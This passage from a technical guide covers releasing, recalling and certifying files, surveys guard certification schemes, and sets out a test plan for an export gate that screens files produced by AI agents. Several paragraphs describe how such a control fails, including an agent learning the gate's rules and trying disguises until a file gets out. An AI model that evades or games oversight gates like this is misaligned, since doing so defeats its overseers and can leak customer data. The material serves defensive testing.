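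For the billing job, SLSA provenance suits the compiled library, which the company builds from reviewed source. An in-toto statement that records the approvers' decisions fits the refund sheet better, because the sheet isn't a software build.

A valid signature shows whose key signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but a harmful file can also have one. Jia Tan, a co-maintainer of xz, signed its backdoored releases. Ghosh cautions that a verified record does not prove a job correct or harmless. The payment program should therefore reject any refund sheet without a valid signature and still apply its own limits to the rest.

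### Recalling a bad release

Sooner or later somebody will approve a harmful file. The company can then use the release record to find who received it and the inventory to find which programs may have acted on it. Before investigating, the company should stop those programs, starting with any that move money or run code.

Recalling a file is easiest where the company controls the recipient's software. The gate can keep a list of withdrawn hashes, and the payment program can check the list before each batch. If finance finds a wrong total in the morning and the batch runs at noon, adding the file's hash to the list stops the payments. If a clerk has edited and saved the sheet, that copy has a different hash, so staff also need to search for copies by their contents.

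The next step is to delete the copies. Statistics Denmark tells researchers to immediately delete files involved in a breach from their computers and mail folders, and to report what happened and when. The gate, however, should keep one locked copy for the investigation.

Deleting a released file does not undo what it has already done. After a bad patch, the company has to remove the change, rebuild every program that included it and replace any credentials the code could have read. After a leak, it has to cancel exposed keys and may have to tell customers. It should also use the signed records to find and recheck other files that passed under the same rule or filter version.

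Once data leaves the company's control, the company may be unable to recall any of it. In April 2026, reports emerged that overseas commercial platforms were listing deidentified data about participants in UK Biobank, a large health research database. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use this case to argue that oversight must continue after an organisation grants access. UK Biobank is now reopening the dataset in stages. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* announces a session on 16 December about what researchers may export from the new platform.

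Health Data Research UK advises assuming that any derived data taken out of a secure environment could become public. The billing company should assume the same about the accountants' report, because it can ask the accountants to delete a copy but can't confirm that they have. It can send the report to its own managers a day earlier, so they have a chance to find a mistake while the company can still withdraw the file.

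## Certifying guards and testing an export gate

Before a bad file gets out and has to be recalled, a company needs assurance that its export gate works. Assurance is evidence from testing, review or proof that a security product works as claimed. Governments get assurance about guards from formal schemes, in which a laboratory examines a product and an authority approves it. The billing company could buy an approved guard, but the approval would not cover the company's own rules for refund sheets or the files its agents produce, so it would have to test those itself.

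### The American approval process

In the United States, an office of the NSA sets the security requirements for guards and oversees their testing. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* explains that the requirements, called Raise the Bar, apply to all cross-domain systems that protect US classified information and all those sold for export. A White House memo of January 2022 made defence and intelligence agencies take inventory of their existing systems, according to Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*.

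The NSA office keeps a list of approved products, called the baseline. Adam says a guard must be on the baseline before the Defense Department will connect it to a classified network, although Top Secret networks may follow a different process. A new guard must pass a lab-based security assessment. *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*, an announcement by the vendor Owl Cyber Defense, describes a process that takes months and includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. Later changes to the guard lead to further assessments.

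| Assessment | What the testers examine |
|---|---|
| Full | Every feature, whether or not the customer plans to use it, with a focus on new and changed ones |
| Delta | Everything that has changed since the previous test |
| Regression | Repairs to problems that a full or delta assessment found |
| Ruleset | The rules that decide what the guard passes; Adam's slides name this test but don't describe it |
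| Site | The guard where it will run, or where staff configure it before delivery |

The site assessment matters because a laboratory can only estimate the risk of a guard in use. After installation, the agency assesses the system as it runs. Inspectors visit later, and the agency has to renew the accreditation every year.

Adam warns that a new guard can take "at least 2-5 years" and cost millions of dollars. Those figures include development, so they don't show how much testing adds. He recommends buying a guard from the baseline if possible, perhaps with new rules, or paying for changes to an existing one. He recommends building a new guard only as a last resort.

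The detailed requirements are on Intelink, a restricted government network, so outsiders cannot check what an approved guard had to pass. Adam's briefings from February and October 2024 both list version 4.1, dated 11 July 2022, but they also say that the office updates the requirements every year, so Intelink may well have a newer version. Products continue to go through the process, and Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl’s XD Bridge ST™ Achieves National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office* (2025) announced that another of the company's guards had completed it. A buyer should ask which version the testers used and when they did the testing.

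The billing company can't read the requirements, so it can't design to them. But it can copy the five kinds of assessment and test against NIST's published AC-4 enhancements instead.

### Common Criteria and its levels

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. The vendor writes a document called a Security Target, which sets out its claims about what the product does and which parts of the product the evaluation covers. An accredited laboratory tests the claims, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. More than 30 countries recognise Common Criteria certificates (Patel, *SoK*, 2026). An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

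The best-known part of the standard is its scale of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the vendor's claims more deeply, so a product that claims little can still reach a high level. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, recall that a version of Windows received EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. They also note that the highest levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the program that implements it.

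The US scheme has dropped the levels. For each category of product, it publishes a protection profile, a fixed set of requirements that the product must match exactly, so vendors can't choose easy claims. This helps someone buying a guard only if the profile covers the guard's purpose. A general profile for network devices, for example, would not require a guard to remove hidden worksheets.

Patel, who performed evaluations between 2019 and 2021, describes several ways a certificate can cover less than a buyer assumes. A vendor can leave a function to the surrounding environment, and the evaluators then assume it works instead of testing it. A guard's Security Target could treat virus scanning this way. A vendor can also draw the evaluation boundary to exclude the most-used features. The certificate also applies only to one version in one configuration, which the customer is supposed to reproduce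 from the vendor's manual. Patel gives no figures for how often any of this happens, and the first-hand experience comes from a single laboratory.

### The UK's Principles-Based Assurance

The UK stopped producing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. *Assurance by Principle* (Spencer, 2023) describes a series of certification schemes since 1985 that each drew complaints about cost and delay. Critics of the UK's own lighter scheme, launched in 2011, also said it encouraged box-ticking. Its successor, Principles-Based Assurance, is meant to give buyers more information than a pass-or-fail certificate at a lower price than an evaluation tailored to one customer.

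The method starts from principles, each describing a security goal. The vendor turns these into specific claims about its product, and assessors collect evidence for or against each claim. Duncan A, NCSC's technical director for assurance, writes in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* that if the evidence falls short, the report states a risk that the buyer has to manage. A vendor can assess its own product or use an NCSC-approved test facility. If a facility validates the evidence, NCSC issues a certificate, which confirms only that the assessment followed the proper process.

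For guards, the method still draws on NCSC's older set of 13 principles, which UKAuthority lists:

- protection against attacks through network protocols, attacks through content, and unauthorised export;
- isolation between sessions, and protection against a compromise that persists;
- the people who use the guard, its management, its audit records and its authentication of users;
- protection of data in transit and at rest;
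- patching, and the integrity of components.

Assessors measure a guard against each principle for a specific use, so a good result for importing email attachments would not apply to exporting refunds. Everfox divides the export principle into four parts, which the billing company could turn into claims of its own.

| Part of the principle | Claim about the refund sheet | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
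| Keep exported data to a minimum | The released sheet has three columns and nothing else | Test sheets with extra columns and hidden worksheets come out with three columns |
| Limit exports to authorised uses | Only the billing job can send refunds to finance | The gate refuses a sheet from another job |
| Bind the data to the authorisation | The gate releases exactly the file that finance approved | The gate blocks a sheet after a tester changes one digit |
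| Match requests with responses | Every sheet answers an open request | The gate refuses a second sheet for a request it has already fulfilled |

A buyer has to check which claims an assessment covered. NCSC's main service under this method, Cyber Resilience Testing, examines how well a product withstands attacks through its public connections. NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) states that the service doesn't seek to assess how well a product performs its intended function, "security or otherwise". A guard could therefore do well in the testing and still let a home address through. NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* says the service assumes a commodity threat, roughly an attacker with widely available tools. NCSC's cross-domain guidance, however, is for organisations that expect targeted attacks.

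NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) describes such an assessment of a cross-domain product. It took several months and produced a view of the risks rather than a pass or fail. NCC Group carried out the assessment and is advertising its work, so its report of a happy customer is weak evidence. A more persuasive detail is that the product's engineers had to write down much of what they knew about why it was secure, which had not been recorded before.

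Products that protect classified data in the UK can go through a separate evaluation called CAPS. ASDNews' *BAE Newest Cross Domain Solution Passes UK CAPS Evaluation* (2024) reports that a large BAE Systems platform passed it.

| | US cross-domain process | Common Criteria | Principles-Based Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | All the guard's features, then the installed system | The claims in the Security Target | Claims derived from principles |
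| By whom | A laboratory certified by the NSA office; then the agency at its site | An accredited laboratory, reviewed by a national authority | The vendor, or a test facility approved by NCSC |
| For which configuration | The tested version, with further tests for changes, rulesets and sites | One version in one evaluated configuration | The product as its claims describe it; for guards, a specific use |
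| Result | A place on the baseline and approval to connect | A certificate | A statement of risks, sometimes with a certificate of process |

The American process is the best model for an export gate because it tests rulesets and sites separately from the product. The British method is the easiest to imitate, since anyone can write claims and look for evidence against them.

### What a certificate supports

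Researchers have found serious flaws in certified products. Janovsky and colleagues cite the ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail vulnerabilities, which allowed attackers to recover private keys from products with high assurance levels. Patel describes a certified PIN-entry device whose case did not protect an internal communication line well enough. These examples show that evaluators can miss important flaws, but they don't show how often this happens with guards, because they involve only chips and payment hardware.

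CISA's *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014) describes a closer example, a flaw in the proxy server that the Dutch company Fox-IT supplied with its data diode. The proxy's administration page did not check that the administrator had intended each request, so an attacker who tricked an administrator could have gained control of the proxy. Fox-IT fixed this in version 1.7.2. The flaw did not affect the diode itself, and data could still flow only in the direction set by the hardware. A buyer of a one-way device should therefore ask whether its certificate covers the software on either side.

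We can't infer much from one advisory about how often guards fail. The NSA's office researches threats to cross-domain systems, but it shares its guidance on restricted networks and may handle flaws there too. The small number of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that guards are reliable.

Updating a certified guard causes problems even if the original evaluation was perfect. If the maker repairs a hole in the guard's spreadsheet filter, a customer can either install the update and run an uncertified version, or keep the known hole until the new version is certified. Common Criteria has maintenance reports for small changes, and the US has delta assessments, but a process that takes months cannot keep up with a filter that needs repairs every few weeks. The customer should usually install the update and rely on its own tests until the new version is certified.

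A new ruleset can undo the protection without any change to the product. If a comments column is added to the refund sheet at finance's request, the guard's software stays the same, but a row can now contain a home address. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* warns that accepting the risk of one use doesn't mean accepting the risk of another, and that a new use may weaken the original one. The directorate also says that its programme for high-assurance equipment is unlikely to evaluate an entire guard, and it encourages buyers to use evaluated components, such as diodes, where they fit.

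No certification scheme covers whether the content is correct. If an agent writes a refund of 215.00 instead of 21.50, the amount still fits the format, so a certified guard would pass it.

Certification is still useful for the parts it covers. A buyer can rarely inspect a vendor's design or interview its engineers, and an evaluation requires the vendor to produce evidence it might never have collected otherwise. Laboratory tests also catch false claims. In one of Patel's illustrations, a Security Target lists twelve combinations of encryption methods, but the evaluator finds that the device offers nine. Usually the vendor has copied the claims from an older product rather than lied.

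There is some statistical support too. Janovsky and colleagues automatically matched records of 5,356 active and archived certificates to public vulnerabilities, and found that some security requirements correlated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. Close to 10% of the matches between products and vulnerability records were wrong. The requirements also may not be the cause, since vendors that accept strict ones may simply be better engineers. But a buyer choosing between two products can use a correlation without knowing its cause.

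An approved system can also replace a worse way of moving files. Mohseni (2025) reports in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that one such system gave Pentagon software teams an alternative to burning discs by hand and carrying them between networks.

A certified diode or verifier is a sensible purchase for the billing company if it was evaluated in the configuration the company will use. A complete certified guard would be hard to justify for one refund sheet a month. Either way, the company should put most of its own effort into testing the rules and the files, which no certificate covers.

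### A test plan with seeded files

The basic tool is a seeded file, an ordinary artifact into which a tester has placed one harmless fault that the gate should catch.

| Seeded file | Check that should respond |
|---|---|
| Refund sheet with an invented home address in the account column | Row format |
| Workbook with a hidden sheet of invented billing histories | Rebuilding |
| Test file containing a fake access key | Secret scanner |
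| ZIP that lists the same file name twice | Archive structure |
| Report containing an invisible character | Permitted characters |
| Patch that makes a harmless change to an editor settings file | Protected files |

The seeds have to be harmless even if the gate fails. The fake key should open nothing, and the account numbers should come from a range that the payment program rejects. Early tests should deliver files to a copy of the finance folder, so that no clerk pays an invented customer.

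When the gate blocks a seeded file, the tester still has to find out why. Patel describes the same difficulty in laboratories, where a record may prove that a device rejected something without proving that it did so for the right reason. A ZIP containing a fake key might fail because it has too many files, in which case the secret scanner may never have run. Each seeded file therefore needs an otherwise identical copy without the seed. The test succeeds if the copy passes, the gate stops or repairs the seeded file, and the log names the check the tester expected.

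Testers should run each filter alone before testing the whole gate, because a later filter can hide a fault in an earlier one. Suppose the secret scanner misses a fifth of the fake keys, but the row-format check rejects all the missed keys in refund sheets. An end-to-end test with refund sheets then gives a perfect score. The scanner's weakness shows only when the same keys appear in a patch, which has no row format to check.

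The end-to-end test finds other faults, such as a spreadsheet that is routed as a PDF or a controller that releases a file before the last verdict arrives. It should also include deliberate failures, such as stopping a filter halfway, filling the log disk or changing a file after approval. The gate should hold the file in every case.

Human reviewers are part of the gate, so the company should also send them a few seeded files unannounced. The reviewers should know that such tests happen, and the company should use the results to improve the screen and the rules. If it punishes individuals for their results, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful.

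The developers of the filters should not see all the seeds. They will adjust a filter until it catches every file they have, and its score on those files then means little. Someone else should keep back a third of the set for the final test and replace any file in it that the developers have seen. The agent should never see any of the set.

### How many files a test needs

A filter with a miss rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of catching all of *n* independent bad files, as in the tests of rebuilding products. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives the number of files needed to rule out a miss rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence:

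*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

A single miss makes a larger test necessary, because the result then fits a worse filter.

| Miss rate to rule out | Files needed with no misses | Files needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A filter that catches all of 300 files probably misses less than about 1% of files like them. If it catches 299, that upper bound rises to about 1.6%. If the developers then repair the filter, they need fresh files to bring the bound back to 1%. Rerunning the same 300 isn't enough, because they now know which file got through.

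The bound assumes that the test files are independent. A script can produce 300 refund sheets in a second by putting a different invented address into each, but a filter that catches one will probably catch them all. If the set contains only 40 designs that differ in ways that might affect detection, the upper bound on the filter's miss rate is about 7%. Mishra's test of secret scanners had the same problem.

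The bound also applies only to the kind of file in the test. With 300 files split equally among the six kinds of seed, a perfect score rules out only a miss rate above about 6% for each kind, and it gives no bound for a seventh kind. Testing with seeds measures protection against accidents and familiar tricks, but it doesn't predict how the gate would do against an agent that tries different disguises until one works.

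Testing the gate on the clean twins gives an estimate of its false-alarm rate. If it wrongly stops 20 of 1,000 harmless files, the estimate is 2%, and the true rate probably lies between about 1.2% and 3.1%. The twins should resemble real exports, because a test set of small, tidy workbooks will produce a lower false-alarm rate than users see in practice.

### Alarms on an ordinary day

A gate whose error rates sound good can still stop far more good files than bad ones. Suppose the company expands its use of agents until the gate handles 10,000 exports a day, 10 of them bad. If the gate catches 95% of the bad files and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones, it would stop about 200 good files and 9.5 bad ones a day on average.

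On average, it then stops 9.5 bad files a day and misses one every two days. It also stops 2% of the 9,990 good files, or about 200. Reviewers see roughly 209 alarms a day, of which one in 22 is real. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 35 hours a day.

| Change to the example | False alarms a day | Bad files missed | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | One every 2 days | 1 in 22 |
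| Detection rises to 99% | 200 | One every 10 days | 1 in 21 |
| False alarms fall to 0.2% | 20 | One every 2 days | 1 in 3 |
| A second, unrelated filter with the same rates | 396 | One every 40 days | 1 in 41 |
| Only one bad file a day | 200 | One every 20 days | 1 in 212 |

Better detection hardly changes the reviewers' workload, because almost all their alarms come from good files. Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes the workload manageable. On paper this catches no more bad files, but in practice it probably would, because a reviewer who finds a real problem in every third file is more likely to read the next one properly. The second filter lets very few bad files reach the recipients but nearly doubles the reviewers' workload. The company should therefore reduce false alarms first, for example by giving the agent the format rules in advance, and add the second filter once the reviewers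 can handle the extra work.

In real use, the company doesn't know that there are 10 bad files a day. It can estimate the number by dividing its average daily catches by the detection rate from its seeded tests. With 9.5 catches and a 95% detection rate, the estimate is 10. But if the seeded faults were easier to catch than real ones, and the gate detects only half of the real ones, the same 9.5 catches mean 19 bad files a day, with 9.5 getting through. The company can tell these cases apart only by checking a random sample of released files by hand and recording every fault that a recipient reports.

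### Retesting after a change

The American delta assessment is a good model for routine maintenance of an export gate. The gate needs a similar assessment after every change to a filter, a rule or the agent's model, with tests chosen according to what changed.

| Change | Tests before the next release |
|---|---|
| A filter update | That filter's seeded files and clean twins, then a short end-to-end run |
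| A new rule or an extra column | New seeds aimed at what the rule now allows, plus the old seeds for that file type |
| A repair after a failed test | The file that failed, new variants of it, and the filter's other seeds |
| A new agent model | Fresh output from the new model on a standard set of jobs |
| A new recipient program or machine | A site test with the real programs and accounts |

A change of model is easy to overlook because the gate's own software stays the same, but the files change. A new model may write its workbooks with a different library, add notes in a column that the old one left blank, or put its tests in an unfamiliar folder. The old seeded files would pass and fail exactly as before, so they would not reveal these differences. The company should give the new model past jobs with invented data, compare its artifacts with the old model's, and plant the seeds in the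 new files. It should run a smaller version of the same test when it changes the agent's instructions.

Whether staff will run these tests depends on how long they take. The short set has 59 files of each of the six kinds, plus their twins, for a total of 708. At 35 seconds per file, it takes just under seven hours on one pipeline or about 41 minutes on ten. It has a 95% chance of exposing a change that breaks the check for one file in 20 of a given kind. The full set has 300 files of each kind, plus their twins. It takes 35 hours on one pipeline but only three and a half on ten, so ten pipelines can run it overnight. An urgent security update can go live after the short set if the full set runs that night.

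The company should record the test results for each version of the scanner. If the scanner caught 300 fake keys in March but only 291 of them in April, the nine it missed matter more than the 97% it still catches, because an update probably broke one rule and the company can use those nine keys to find it.

### Outside testers

Staff who built a gate tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they built it, so the company should bring in outside testers before the gate first handles real customer data, after any redesign, and perhaps once a year. Economists criticise Common Criteria because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. A company testing its own gate has less reason to want a lenient test, but the manager who bought the gate may want one. The testers should report to someone other than that manager and receive the same fee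 whatever they find.

The testers should get the design, the rules and the list of consumers at the start. An agent inside the sandbox could learn these over months, so making the testers spend days finding them out wastes time, even if it makes the test look more realistic. The testers should work on a copy of the gate with invented data and try to get a harmless marker through it to a recipient. One of them can be an AI agent, preferably a more capable one than the company normally uses.

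Testers' failure to get the marker out is stronger evidence when they had more time and skill, so their report should state how many days they spent and what they did not try. Spencer recommends that British assurance reports rank the areas where further testing would add the most. The company should ask for the same ranking and start the next round of testing with the top area.
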